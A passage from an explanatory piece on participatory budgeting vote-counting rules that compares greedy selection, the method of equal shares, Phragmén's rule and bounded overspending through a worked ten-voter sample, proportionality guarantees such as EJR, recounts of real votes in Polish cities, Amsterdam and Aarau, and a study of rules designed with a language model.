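Project 4 has the lowest price, so the rule funds it first. Its six supporters pay 233.33 each and have 16.67 left. After that, no remaining project's supporters have enough money between them to fund it. Project 5 has more votes than project 1, but three of its five supporters have spent nearly all their money on project 4. The rule stops after funding one project, with 1,100 of the 2,500 unspent.

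### Spending the rest of the budget

On real ballots, equal shares by itself often spends about half the budget or less, because voters have money left but too few of them agree on what to buy. Cities therefore add a second step, called completion.

One method, called Add1, raises everyone's starting share by one unit of currency and runs the whole rule again. It repeats this until no further project fits within the real budget, or until the next increase would overspend it. In the sample, nothing changes until the share reaches 267. Voters 1 and 5 then have 33.67 each left after paying for project 4, voters 2 and 6 still have 267 each, and together they can just afford project 1. Projects 1 and 4 now cost 2,000 in total. Every other project costs at least 800 and only 500 remains, so the process ends. The ten shares add up to 2,670, which is more than the town has, but the list stays within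 budget because the voters never spend all of their shares.

The other method keeps the projects funded by equal shares and spends the remaining money using the greedy rule. In the sample, spending the remaining 1,100 by number of votes funds project 5. The result is projects 4 and 5, the same as greedy by votes alone. The choice of completion method therefore determines whether voters 4 and 7 or voters 2 and 6 get nothing in this sample.

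Add1 keeps closer to the idea of equal shares, but it can stop too early. *Streamlining Equal Shares* (Kraiczy, Robinson and Elkind, 2025) describes a real vote in which this happens. At a certain share, the rule selects an asphalt project that exceeds the budget, so Add1 goes back one step and ends with less than 15% of the money spent. If it had continued, a gravel project would have replaced the asphalt one, and the town would have spent 60%. The step size also depends on the currency, since one US dollar is worth about 16,000 Indonesian rupiah. Kraiczy and colleagues propose a simplified version of equal shares in which everyone who pays for a project pays the same amount. This makes it easy to calculate the next share at which anything changes and jump to it.

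With score utility, equal shares instead funds project 1 in the sample at 150 per supporter, then project 5 at 200, and stops with 900 left. Either completion method then adds project 2, which gives the same result as greedy by votes per cost.

### Phragmén's sequential rule

The Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén devised a related rule in the 1890s. Voters start with nothing and receive money at the same steady rate. As soon as a project's supporters together have enough to pay for it, the rule funds it and resets their accounts to zero. It stops when the next project would exceed the budget. In the sample, the rule funds project 1 when each voter has received 150, project 5 at 200 and project 2 at 375. Project 4 would come next but no longer fits the budget.

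Phragmén's rule can be wasteful. In an example from Peters and colleagues, 100 voters have $200 to spend. All of them support project B, which costs $200, and one also supports project C, which costs $1. Once each voter has received a dollar, the rule funds C. That leaves $199, which isn't enough for B.

Equal shares with cost utility avoids the mistake. It funds B because B costs its supporters one cent per dollar of benefit, compared with one dollar for C. With score utility, it makes the same mistake as Phragmén's rule. C would cost its only supporter $1, while B would cost each voter $2, so C is funded first and B becomes unaffordable.

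### The sample results compared

The rules produce three different lists from the same ten ballots.

| Rule | Projects | Spent | Voters with nothing | Total cost utility | Total score utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy by votes; equal shares (cost utility) with greedy completion | 4, 5 | 2,400 | 2, 6 | 13,400 | 11 |
| Greedy by votes per cost; equal shares (score utility) with either completion; Phragmén | 1, 2, 5 | 2,400 | 8 | 10,600 | 13 |
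| Equal shares (cost utility) with Add1 | 1, 4 | 2,000 | 4, 7 | 10,800 | 10 |

In this comparison, the choice between cost and score utility matters more than the choice between greedy and equal shares. Equal shares with cost utility and Add1 also does rather badly. It leaves as many voters with nothing as greedy by votes does, and both its totals are lower.

*Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) includes another example with ten voters, which gives the opposite impression. The budget is $1 million, and greedy by votes funds three projects, but three of the voters support none of them. Equal shares funds a different set of three, and every voter supports at least one, although total cost utility falls from $5.3 million to $3.44 million. It is easy to construct a small example that favours either rule, so such examples can explain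 how the rules work but can't settle which is better.

### What a proportional rule guarantees

A guarantee must hold for every possible set of ballots. The best-known guarantee for budget votes, extended justified representation (EJR), applies to any group of voters who all support the same set of projects and whose combined share of the budget would pay for that set. At least one member of the group must be at least as well off with the funded projects as they would have been with that set.

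In symbols, take a group of voters $S$ and a set of projects $T$ such that every voter in $S$ supports every project in $T$, and

$$\text{cost}(T)\le\frac{|S|}{n}\,b.$$

EJR requires that some voter $i$ in $S$ has $u_i(W)\ge u_i(T)$, where $W$ is the list of funded projects.

With cost utility, a fast rule sometimes can't satisfy EJR. For example, a single voter with a budget of 10 might support three projects that cost 6, 5 and 5. EJR requires funding the two projects that cost 5, since together they give the voter a utility of 10. But all three projects have the same price per unit of utility, so equal shares might buy the one that costs 6 and have too little left for either of the others. With many projects, finding the best combination is the knapsack problem again.

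The usual solution is to allow a shortfall of less than one project. EJR up to one project holds if some $i$ in $S$ has

$$u_i(W)\ge u_i(T)\quad\text{or}\quad u_i(W\cup\{p\})>u_i(T)\ \text{ for some } p\in T\setminus W.$$

In the example, the voter has 6. Adding a project that costs 5 would bring the total to 11, which is more than 10, so the weaker guarantee holds. The extra project is only for comparison and doesn't have to fit within the budget.

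The weaker version needs two conditions to be a meaningful guarantee. The extra project must come from $T$, because otherwise any result could satisfy the guarantee through a single very valuable project unrelated to the group's claim. The inequality must also be strict. If a group could afford one project and its members got nothing, adding that project would give them only what they were owed, so a strict inequality counts the result as a violation. With approval ballots and score utility, the strict inequality makes the two versions identical.

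Peters and colleagues proved that equal shares always satisfies EJR up to one project. In their proof, the group can afford the projects in $T$ as long as every member can still pay their part. The rule always buys the project with the lowest cost per unit of utility, so everything the members have paid for by then was at least as good value as the projects in $T$. The first member who has too little left to pay for the next project has spent the rest of their share, and has got at least as much utility for that money as $T$ would have given.

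The greedy rule offers no such protection. In Nelissen's town, each of the three losing districts has local projects that all its residents support and that its share of the budget could cover, yet nobody in those districts gets anything.

### Voters 4 and 7

The sample shows that the guarantee may do little for an individual voter. Equal shares with cost utility and Add1 funds projects 1 and 4, which leaves voters 4 and 7 without any project they supported. Both supported project 5, as did voters 3, 9 and 10. Together the five were entitled to 1,250 and the project costs only 1,000, so the group appears to have been denied its due.

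EJR still holds. It requires only that one member of the group get at least one funded project, or at least 1,000 when utility is measured by cost. Voters 3, 9 and 10 each meet this requirement because they also supported project 4, which was funded and is worth 1,400. Voters 4 and 7 agreed with them about project 5 but gain nothing from project 4.

No rule can always remedy this by making every member of such a group as well off as the group's projects would have made them. In the sample, no list within the budget gives all ten voters something. Voter 8 supported only project 4 and voter 7 only project 5, so both projects would have to be funded. That would leave 100, and voters 2 and 6 would get nothing, although they belong to a group that could have afforded project 1.

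EJR is somewhat stronger than "at least one member" suggests, because it also applies to smaller groups within the group. Any four of project 5's five supporters could afford it, so any four must include someone who gets something. This means at most three of the five can be left out.

EJR doesn't distinguish between the rules here, because all three lists in the comparison table satisfy it under either measure of utility. Greedy by votes can violate EJR but may satisfy it in a particular vote, so we need real ballots to measure how often greedy counts treat groups unfairly.

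Researchers have also looked for other ways to measure proportionality. Phragmén's rule can violate EJR, which might suggest that it is clearly less fair than equal shares. But Filos-Ratsikas, Gogulapati and Kalantzis (2026), in *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting*, looked at the average number of funded projects that members of a group support, and found that the two rules have essentially the same worst case. For equal shares, the average is at least

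$$\frac12\left(\frac{\text{cost}(T)}{\max_{p\in T}\text{cost}(p)}-1\right).$$

A group that could afford five projects of equal cost is therefore guaranteed an average of at least two per member. That is well below five, but the average reflects the whole group instead of only its best-off member.

EJR also guarantees nothing to groups whose members want different things. A neighbourhood might be able to afford a set of local improvements that would benefit every resident a lot, even though no single improvement appeals to everyone. Full justified representation covers such groups by counting what each member would gain from the whole set. Finding a list that satisfies it exactly is computationally very hard when voters can give different scores to different projects. *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Neoh and Teh, 2026) gives a fast algorithm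 that satisfies it up to one project, and exactly on approval ballots with score utility.

### Is proportionality worth the loss in total benefit?

Kraiczy and colleagues argue for proportionality by pointing out that under greedy by votes, 51% of voters can control 100% of the money if they support enough projects to use it up. They think that if 10% of residents vote for cycling projects, about 10% of the budget should go to cycling.

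Many cities already accept part of this argument, since they divide the budget among districts before the vote. Peters and colleagues point out that this has drawbacks: a park on the boundary between two districts has to belong to one of them, so residents of the other can't vote for it, and parents or cyclists spread across the city can't combine their votes. Equal shares protects such groups without anyone having to define them in advance, because it uses only which projects each voter supported.

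Majoritarians reply that total benefit matters more, and that a small group shouldn't be able to block something most people want. Their best example is a real vote in Helenka, a district of Zabrze, Poland. The budget was 310,000, and residents could choose between improved sports facilities, which cost 310,000 and had 403 supporters, and a plant sculpture, which cost 6,000 and had 11. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues show that equal shares would fund the sculpture and leave 97% of voters with nothing. The sculpture's 11 supporters were entitled to about 8,200, so EJR requires funding it, even in its "up to one project" form. The other 403 voters had about 301,800 between them, slightly too little for the sports facilities. Completion can't help, because the 304,000 left after buying the sculpture is also too little.

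That result is hard to defend, but proportionality is not solely to blame. Greedy selection by votes per cost would also choose the sculpture, which has 1.8 votes per 1,000 against 1.3 for the sports facilities. The problem arises when one project is so large that it leaves no room for anything else. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues saw no such paradox in votes where every project cost at most 30% of the budget. A city could impose that limit, at the risk of excluding some popular ideas, or use the ballots to choose between the equal-shares list and the greedy one. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues prefer a modified rule that lets voters overspend their shares within limits, which makes the guarantee only approximate.

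The more general form of the reply concerns how much total benefit a city gives up. Baychkov, Brill and Peters (2025), in *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares*, calculate the worst case. If the cheapest project costs $c_{\min}$ and the most expensive $c_{\max}$, completed equal shares always achieves at least this fraction of the highest possible total utility:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{c_{\min}}{b}}-\frac{c_{\min}+c_{\max}}{b}.$$

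For a budget of $1 million and projects that cost between $10,000 and $30,000, the guarantee is only 16%, compared with 97% for the greedy rule. No rule that satisfies EJR up to one project can guarantee much more than 16%.

This loss is less alarming given the kind of vote that produces it. Suppose 1,000 residents have $1 million to spend, and every project costs $10,000. One hundred of them all support the same 100 projects. The other 900 belong to 90 clubs of ten people, and each club supports only its own project. The greedy rule funds the first group's 100 projects, for a total score utility of 10,000. Equal shares funds ten of those projects and one for each club, for a total of 1,900, or 19% of the maximum. But the greedy rule reaches that maximum by funding nothing that the other 900 residents support.

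So maximising total benefit differs from majority rule. The first group has such a large influence on the total because each member supports 100 projects, while each club member supports one. Someone who objects to the sculpture in Helenka because it leaves most people with nothing should object to the greedy result here for the same reason. The list with the highest total benefit also depends on how benefit is measured, and in the sample, cost utility and score utility rank different lists first.

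These worst cases are rare, and proportional rules lose much less on real ballots. The majoritarian reply is strongest where one large project has overwhelming support and the budget can't be divided. The case for proportionality is much stronger where the budget pays for dozens of projects, because a minority can get its share without depriving the majority of much.

A city could also use both rules. In *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting*, Baychkov, Brill and Utke (2026) propose allocating, for example, 60% of the budget with the greedy rule and the remaining 40% with equal shares, much as some parliaments combine district seats with proportional ones. The second step can give more money to voters who got little from the first. But it can't guarantee more proportionality than it could with its own part of the budget alone, because the first step might fund something hardly anyone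 supports.

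## What happens when real votes are recounted

Researchers recount real ballots to find out how the rules behave outside the worst cases. Faliszewski and colleagues did this for seven Polish cities in 2023, and later recounts mostly draw on the same library and use similar measures.

### The recount of seven Polish cities

The data came from Warsaw (2017–2023), Wrocław (2015–2021), Kraków (2018–2022), Katowice and Zabrze (2020–2021), and Częstochowa and Gdańsk (2020). The researchers counted the same ballots from each city in two ways. In the first, they kept the official arrangement, with a separate vote in each district and usually another for citywide projects, and combined the winners. In the second, they pooled all the projects and money across the city.

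Besides average cost utility and score utility, the researchers calculated the exclusion ratio, which is the fraction of voters who supported none of the funded projects. Because an average can rise when only a few people gain a lot, they also calculated an improvement margin, which is the percentage of voters who do better under one rule minus the percentage who do worse.

Another measure, power inequality, concerns how much of the spending each voter influenced. It divides the cost of each funded project among its supporters, in proportion to the scores they gave it:

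$$\text{share}_i(W)=\sum_{p\in W}\text{cost}(p)\,\frac{s_i(p)}{t_p}.$$

Here $t_p$ is the total of all voters' scores for project $p$. If everyone had equal influence, each voter's share would be $b/n$. Power inequality is the average distance between voters' shares and $b/n$, divided by $b/n$. In the sample record from Wieliczka, $b/n$ is 250. Greedy by votes gives voter 3 a share of 433 and voter 2 nothing, and its power inequality is 0.48. Equal shares with cost utility and Add1, which did rather badly in the earlier comparison, does better here, at 0.41.

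The amount equal shares spent depended heavily on the completion method. Alone, it spent only 32% of the money in the single pool and 50% in the separate votes. Add1 raised this to 98% and 88%, and a greedy step at the end brought it to 99.9% and 95%. The researchers also tried counting every voter as a very weak supporter of every project, so that somebody could always pay, but this gave the worst results for average utility, exclusion and power inequality. They settled on Add1 followed by the greedy step.

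In Warsaw's single pool, switching from greedy by votes to this version of equal shares raised average score utility by 43% and cut the exclusion ratio from 16% to 6%. Average cost utility fell by 13%, the largest loss in any of the cities. The improvement margin was 59 percentage points by score utility and 17 by cost utility, so more voters gained than lost on both measures. Voters who lost cost utility must have lost more on average than the others gained, probably because they had supported several of the large projects that the greedy rule funds. This weakens the majoritarian case against equal shares, at least in Warsaw, because the greedy rule's higher total cost utility depends on large gains for a smaller number of people.

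The 43% figure is weaker evidence for proportionality than it looks. Greedy by votes doesn't try to maximise the number of supported projects, so a rule that favours cheaper projects can easily beat it on that measure. Greedy by votes per cost always comes within one project of the highest possible score utility, so a city could have had roughly the same gain, or a larger one, without a proportional rule. When Faliszewski and colleagues used score utility for both rules, the results were close, with equal shares leaving out slightly fewer voters and spreading influence slightly more evenly, but giving slightly lower average utility. Their strong result is about replacing the plain vote count, which is still important because most cities use that count.

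### Separate districts or one pool

Cities often give each district its own budget so that no part of town goes without. The recount suggests that this leaves voters worse off on average. Under equal shares, a single citywide pool gave much higher average utility and a much lower exclusion ratio than separate district votes, because some districts had no popular projects of their own and their residents would rather have funded citywide ones.

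Warsaw's 2021 vote included two projects for the same road, Modlińska Street. A proposal for new plants, on the citywide ballot, would have cost 435,000 złoty and got 12,463 votes, including 4,365 from voters in the district of Białołęka. A proposal for a new pavement, on Białołęka's district ballot, cost 630,000 złoty and got 1,932 votes. The city funded the pavement but not the plants, because the pavement faced weaker competition in the district vote than the plants did in the citywide one.

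A single pool might let some districts take money from others. To check, the researchers compared the share of spending that each district's voters influenced with the district's share of voters. The table gives the average gap as a percentage of what the district should have had.

| City | Equal shares, one pool | Greedy, separate districts | Greedy, one pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Częstochowa | 23% | 28% | 39% |
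| Gdańsk | 27% | 33% | 46% |
| Katowice | 19% | 26% | 51% |
| Kraków | 8% | 24% | 23% |
| Warsaw | 20% | 41% | 41% |
| Wrocław | 15% | 26% | 22% |
| Zabrze | 38% | 124% | 41% |

Equal shares in one pool came closest to the target in all seven cities, even though it ignores where people live. This is partly because the measure counts voters, not residents, so a city that sets district budgets by population will miss the target if turnout differs between districts. (A city that prefers to go by population could still use one pool and give larger starting shares to voters from districts with low turnout.) In Częstochowa, Gdańsk and Katowice, pooling the money under the greedy rule made the gaps considerably wider (last column), so a city that abolishes its districts should probably change its counting rule too.

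### Spending by type of project

Warsaw labels its projects by topic. Faliszewski and colleagues used these labels to compare the votes for each topic with the spending on it in the district votes from 2020 to 2023. They gave each voter one vote, divided it equally among the projects the voter approved, and divided each project's part among its labels.

Some of the widest gaps were in the district of Bielany. In 2020, education got 33% of the vote there, but the greedy rule spent 5% of the money on it. Equal shares would have spent 26%. Under the greedy rule, public space got 30% of the money with 20% of the vote, and sport got 26% of the money with 16% of the vote. Results were similar in the next three years.

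Spending doesn't have to match vote shares exactly. If education projects are cheap, a city might fund every one of them and still spend less than a third of its budget on education. Low costs can't explain most of the gap in Bielany, because equal shares spent 26% of the budget on education projects from the same ballot. Bielany is an extreme case, but greedy spending was further from the vote shares than equal-shares spending in 93% of the district votes.

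### Amsterdam and the larger samples

Nelissen asked the same question about Amsterdam and found a smaller difference. He excluded votes with missing data, fewer than 100 voters or fewer than ten projects. That left 35 votes from 2019 to 2022, with a median of 3,218 voters, 34 projects and a budget of €250,000. Equal shares moved 17% of the budget to other projects when a greedy step completed it, and 21% when Add1 ran before the greedy step.

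The share of voters with at least one funded project rose from 94% to 96% or 97%. Nelissen points out that this roughly halves the number who get nothing, a difference of about 70 people in a typical vote. The greedy rule had left out far fewer people in Amsterdam than in Warsaw's pool. The voters who gained were a minority who had little to begin with, while most voters lost a small amount of cost utility. In the 15 votes with topic labels, he found no significant change in how well spending matched the ballots, so the Bielany result may not hold everywhere.

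His three worked cases show how much the effect varies. In Diamantbuurt, both rules funded the same €63,300 of projects. The greedy rule added container gardens for €29,000, and equal shares replaced them with a playground renovation and a music project for €28,250 in total. In Noord Oost, equal shares replaced a €59,000 garden with 11 small projects, including walking groups and a fashion show. In Geuzenveld-Slotermeer, the greedy rule spent more than half the money on fountains and a playground makeover. Equal shares would have spent it on 14 projects, among them a greenhouse, sports facilities for young people, karaoke and activities for lonely women. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how long the projects last, and a playground lasts much longer than a karaoke evening.

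Papasotiropoulos and colleagues recounted all 1,274 votes that Pabulib held at the time. The table shows their averages. They used Add1 and a greedy step to complete equal shares. The last column shows bounded overspending, the modified rule they prefer.

| Measure | Greedy by votes | Equal shares | Bounded overspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost utility relative to greedy | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Score utility relative to greedy | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
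| Exclusion ratio | 19.9% | 17.6% | 16.2% |

As in 2023, equal shares lowers both cost utility and the exclusion ratio, but the trade-off looks less attractive. Cost utility falls by 16% on average, and the exclusion ratio by only about two percentage points. Much of the difference comes from small votes, which are common in Pabulib because Polish cities hold many district votes. Where there were only a few projects, equal shares left out considerably more voters than the greedy rule, often for the same reason as in Helenka, where a cheap project with 11 supporters blocked one with 403. In medium and large votes, the greedy rule left out significantly more. The averages also give a small district's vote as much weight as a citywide vote with tens of thousands of ballots. The Warsaw result is therefore a fair guide to large votes with many projects, but a poor guide to neighbourhood votes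 with only two or three.

### How often greedy counts are unfair

To measure how often greedy counts violate EJR, researchers have recently used a stricter version of the test called EJR+, which is easier to check. Take any group of voters $S$ who all support some unfunded project $p$. "Up to any project", the version for cost utility, requires that at least one member $i$ has

$$u_i(W)+\text{cost}(p)>\frac{|S|}{n}\,b.$$

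Under EJR, a group has to agree on a whole set of projects before it has a claim. Here, one shared project is enough.

Papasotiropoulos and colleagues found that greedy by votes failed this test in 26% of the approval votes. In their 2026 study of mixed rules, Baychkov and colleagues also found that the greedy rule passed in most of the 313 votes they used, each with at least 20 projects. They then measured how much larger every group's claim could be before a result failed. For the mixtures of greedy and equal shares they tried, including greedy alone, the average across votes was between 1.5 and 2.9 times.

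Nelissen's example of a town where one district takes everything is therefore not typical of greedy counts. However, EJR+ is a lenient test because, like EJR, it needs only one satisfied member per group. The exclusion ratio and the spending by topic reveal some unfairness that EJR+ misses.

The same study tested splitting a city's budget between the greedy rule and equal shares, in steps of 10%. Failures rose clearly only when the greedy part reached 80%, and the best combinations gave it 60 to 90%. These results don't establish that a small amount of equal shares is enough, because when the greedy part was 90%, equal shares spent less than 1% of the total budget and a final greedy step spent most of what remained. Raising the voters' starting shares increased the amount spent by equal shares to only 8%.

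Some of the benefit comes from splitting the budget itself, because a project that costs more than the first part can't win in the first step. With at least 20 projects on the ballot, this often leads to a more proportional list. In small votes it can rule out the one big project that most people want, so the main results exclude those votes. Splitting also did badly when the greedy rule had only 10 to 30% of the budget, because it soon ran out of popular projects that fit and funded less popular ones. Baychkov and colleagues largely fixed this by stopping the rule at the first popular project that no longer fit and passing the remaining money to the next step.

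Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues applied their own measure, the average number of funded projects that a group's members support, to 100 elections. They sampled up to 5,000 sets of projects of each size, from one to 15. For each set, they looked for voters who supported every project in it and picked the worst-off group of them large enough to pay for the set. Equal shares and Phragmén's rule, both with greedy completion, beat the greedy-by-votes rule in most elections, and Phragmén's rule did slightly better than equal shares. The greedy rule was the single best in only two elections.

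This supports the 2023 finding, with a qualification. The measure counts projects regardless of cost, and the study used the score-utility version of equal shares, which favours cheap projects, while its greedy rule ranked projects by votes alone. Some of the gap must come from this difference in how the rules treat cost, and a greedy rule that ranked projects by votes per cost would have been a harder test. Completion also mattered here. In one of the votes the paper discusses in detail, equal shares without completion came last, behind greedy.

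### A field test in Aarau

In 2023 the Swiss town of Aarau used equal shares for a binding vote called Stadtidee ("City Idea"). Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues helped design the process and studied the result in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025). Residents proposed 161 ideas, of which 33 reached the ballot. Each of the 1,703 voters had ten points to spread over at least three projects.

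Equal shares funded 17 projects, while the greedy rule would have funded seven from the same ballots. Five districts got more projects than under the greedy rule and none got fewer. Most of the benefit went to the edges of the town. Voters surveyed in the town also judged equal shares fairer.

The best-known losing project was "Wild bees' paradise", which was the third most popular, chosen by 33.6% of voters, but cost 40% of the budget. Its supporters started with about a third of the money, so they couldn't have paid for it even if they had spent their whole share on it. Add1 raises the starting shares, but by then many supporters have spent money on other projects. "Open Children Studio", which cost 18% of the budget, also lost. Pournaras and colleagues calculate that the cheaper projects funded in their place represented 75% of voters, compared with 50% for the two losing projects together.

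Supporters of the bees could fairly reply that one large project may do more good than several small ones. A town might still regret having 17 modest projects and nothing large. The ballots can't settle this because they record only how many people wanted each project and how strongly.

### Do proportional rules sacrifice large projects?

The result in Aarau was typical. Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024) recounted 811 votes in *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* and found that equal shares was less likely than the greedy rule to fund the four most popular projects on a ballot. Popular projects are often expensive, and equal shares tends to replace them with a larger number of cheap ones.

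The data for 345 of the votes labeled each project by the area it would affect. Under equal shares, the proportion of spending that went to public space fell by an average of seven percentage points, while urban greenery lost six and public transport and roads lost five. Welfare, culture and education gained. Education's proportion of spending rose by about ten points, and the proportion of money requested for welfare projects that voters secured rose by 25 points. Maharjan and colleagues worry that equal shares could hold back environmental projects, which are often costly by nature.

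Their own breakdown by cost shows that price can't be the whole reason. They sorted the projects in each vote into four groups, from very cheap to very expensive. Transport's loss did come from very expensive projects, but greenery's loss came mainly from cheap ones, and its very expensive projects kept the same share of the spending. The greedy rule had also funded more greenery than its share of the proposals would suggest, so some of greenery's loss is a correction.

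In this study, "impact" refers to the label on a proposal. The study didn't measure what the projects achieved, so a tree-planting scheme counts as environmental whether or not the trees survive. The study is good evidence that the method of equal shares changes what a city funds, but it can't show that the city is worse off as a result.

One answer is to propose smaller projects. Maharjan and colleagues suggest adding to a network of cycle lanes gradually, in different parts of the city, instead of putting a single huge network on the ballot. This works for cycle lanes and trees, but not for a swimming pool, which can't be used until it is finished.

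### Letting voters overspend

Papasotiropoulos and colleagues change the rule instead. With bounded overspending, supporters who are slightly short of a project's cost can still buy it, but the project competes at a worse price.

For each project that still fits within the budget, the rule considers payments that cover only a fraction $\alpha$ of the cost. It calculates $\rho$, the highest price any supporter would then pay per unit of benefit, and finds the lowest value of $\rho/\alpha$. If supporters can cover only half of a project's cost, this ratio is therefore twice $\rho$. The rule funds the project with the lowest ratio and charges its supporters the full cost, resetting any overdrawn account to zero.

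In the sample record, after equal shares with cost utility selects project 4, the supporters of project 1 are 66.67 short of its cost. Bounded overspending still lets them buy it, because they can cover 89% of the cost and no other affordable project has a better ratio. It therefore selects projects 1 and 4, as Add1 does, but in a single run.

In Helenka, the 403 supporters of the sports facilities can cover 403/414 of the cost. With equal payments, $\rho$ is 1/403, so the ratio is

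$$\frac{\rho}{\alpha}=\frac{414}{403^2}\approx 0.0025,$$

compared with 1/11, or about 0.09, for the plant sculpture. The sports facilities win easily. More generally, suppose $x$ of $n$ voters support a project that needs the whole budget, and all the others support something they can afford. The large project wins if $n/x^2<1/(n-x)$, which happens when it has the support of more than about 61.8% of voters. That is close to the three-fifths or two-thirds majority that many constitutions require for major decisions.

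On Pabulib's records, bounded overspending left out fewer voters than either of the other rules and recovered some of the cost utility that equal shares loses. It failed the proportionality test EJR+ in fewer than 5% of the approval-ballot elections. Baychkov and colleagues independently found support for the rule. Among the alternatives they tried, only bounded overspending could be mixed with the greedy rule to slightly beat equal shares on both proportionality and total cost utility.

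Its formal guarantee is much weaker. A group $S$ can fall short of its claim by one project and a further

$$\frac{n-|S|}{2|S|}\cdot\max_p\,\text{cost}(p).$$

For a group of 10% of voters, the second part is 4.5 times the cost of the most expensive project. If any project costs about 2% of the budget or more, the rule may guarantee such a group nothing. A city would be relying more on the rule's good record in past votes than on a proof.

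The rule can also waste money. Suppose 1,000 voters share $10 to spend on projects that cost $1 each. Seven hundred of them support the same ten projects, and the other 300 each support one project that nobody else supports. Bounded overspending buys seven of the shared projects, which uses up the 700 voters' money, and then three projects with one supporter each. Equal shares with Add1 would buy all ten shared projects. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues offer a second version that, before it lets anyone overspend on a project, temporarily adds the same amount to every voter's account and checks whether they could buy something better. This version also funds the ten shared projects, and on real votes it performs almost the same as the first.

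### Rules written by a language model

Researchers designed bounded overspending as one compromise between total benefit and proportionality. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, used a language model to search for others. Their system keeps a collection of rules written as computer code and gives the model some of them as examples for writing new ones. It runs each new rule on real voting records and scores it by total utility, with a penalty for unfairness. Rules with high scores are more likely to be used as examples in the next round.

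The penalty is based on the stricter standard that would have protected voters 4 and 7 in the Wieliczka sample. It requires that every member of a group, not just one, get what the group is owed. No rule can always meet this standard, so the system measures how close each result comes. Measuring this directly would require checking every possible group of voters, and the number of groups doubles with each additional voter. Thach and colleagues proved that it is enough to check the largest group for each set of projects, because if all its members are satisfied, so are the members of any smaller group within it.

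The tests covered more than 600 votes from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. The new rules generally gave higher total utility than existing proportional rules, with a similar degree of fairness. This is good evidence that equal shares could be improved for ordinary ballots. But the model's rules are fair only on average over the records tested, whereas equal shares has a proof of fairness that covers any set of ballots. People also have to set the size of the penalty, which determines how much total benefit a city gives up for fairness. Residents would probably find it hard to challenge a formula whose only justification is that it scored well.

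### Ballots made for another rule

In all these recounts, people proposed projects and voted under one rule, almost always a greedy one, and researchers then counted the ballots under another. Maharjan and colleagues acknowledge that with a different rule, residents would probably have proposed different projects, perhaps cheaper ones, and might have voted differently. A recount shows exactly what equal shares would have done with an existing set of ballots, but it is a less reliable forecast of what would happen if a city adopted the rule and everybody knew about it.

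Some evidence suggests that a city's voting rules affect what people propose. Faliszewski and colleagues compared Warsaw, where voters can approve many projects, with Wrocław, where they choose one local and one citywide project. The distribution of project costs suggested that Wrocław's format discourages small proposals. In Aarau, where people knew in advance that the town would use equal shares, the average proposal would cost 14% of the budget. According to Pournaras and colleagues, that is 48% less than a typical proposal in 345 earlier votes counted with the greedy rule.

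If people normally respond to equal shares by proposing cheaper projects, recounts may underestimate the method's benefits. Problems like the one in Helenka would become rarer, since they arise only when a project takes up nearly the whole budget. Pournaras and colleagues found a larger gain in representation in Aarau than in a recount of 38 similar past votes, which they attribute to cheaper proposals and more winners. But Aarau also differed from those votes in being a new process in a fairly small Swiss town, with researchers closely involved and a ballot that made everyone choose at least three projects. With only one such vote, we can't separate the effect of the counting rule from the effects of these other differences.

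Aarau's comparison of 17 winners with seven also relies on a recount, but from equal shares to the greedy rule. The greedy rule would have picked the seven from proposals and ballots made for equal shares. If the town had announced a greedy count, people might have proposed fewer small projects, and supporters of the bee project might have campaigned differently.

Wieliczka, the Polish town the sample record is named after, has also used equal shares in a real vote, the Green Million. From the recounts, Maharjan and colleagues expected public space's share of the spending to be seven percentage points lower than under a greedy count, but it was six points higher. The likely reason is that the town had asked for environmentally friendly projects, and most of the proposals were for greenery, public space and environmental protection. The result therefore probably has little to do with how people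 respond to a counting rule.

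## Ballots that record strength of support

The recounts applied different rules to the same ballots, but a city can also change the ballot. More than half of the files in Pabulib come from votes in which residents could only approve a project or pass over it. Someone who would quite like a new bench and badly needs a safer crossing gives each of them one tick. Other formats let voters show how strongly they support each project, but these take more effort to fill in, and when voters assign points, one person's ten may not mean the same as another's.

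### Six ballot formats

The table gives exact definitions. Those for approval, ranking, scoring and cumulative ballots follow the ones that Faliszewski and colleagues wrote for Pabulib.

| Ballot | What voter $i$ gives project $p$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | $s_i(p)\in\{0,1\}$ | at most $k$ approvals |
| Ranking | a place in a strict order | a minimum and maximum number of places |
| Scoring | a number from a fixed range | none on the total |
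| Cumulative | $s_i(p)\ge 0$ points | $\sum_p s_i(p)\le S$ |
| Quadratic | $v_i(p)\ge 0$ votes | $\sum_p v_i(p)^2\le T$ |
| Knapsack | $s_i(p)\in\{0,1\}$ | $\sum_p \text{cost}(p)\,s_i(p)\le b$ |

Here $S$ is the number of points each voter has, $T$ the number of tokens, and $b$ the city's budget.

On a quadratic ballot, voters spend tokens on votes, and each extra vote for the same option takes more tokens than the last. In the usual scheme, given in *Mastering AI* (2024), one vote for an option takes 1 token, two take 4 and three take 9, so the second vote takes 3 tokens and the third takes 5. A voter who keeps adding votes until the next one isn't worth the tokens should end up with votes in proportion to how much they care about each option, as long as they think every vote is equally likely to affect the result.

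The table compares the formats using voter 1 from the Wieliczka sample. Her approvals are real, but the benefits in the third column, which the five projects would give her, are invented. The other columns show how she would fill in each ballot honestly.

| Project | Cost | Benefit | Approve up to 3 | Rank | Score 0–10 | 100 points | Votes for 100 tokens | Fill the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
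| 4 | 1,400 | 35 | yes | 1st | 10 | 35 | 7 | yes |
| 2 | 800 | 25 | yes | 2nd | 7 | 25 | 5 | yes |
| 1 | 600 | 20 | yes | 3rd | 6 | 20 | 4 | – |
| 7 | 1,200 | 15 | – | 4th | 4 | 15 | 3 | – |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5 | – | 5th | 1 | 5 | 1 | – |

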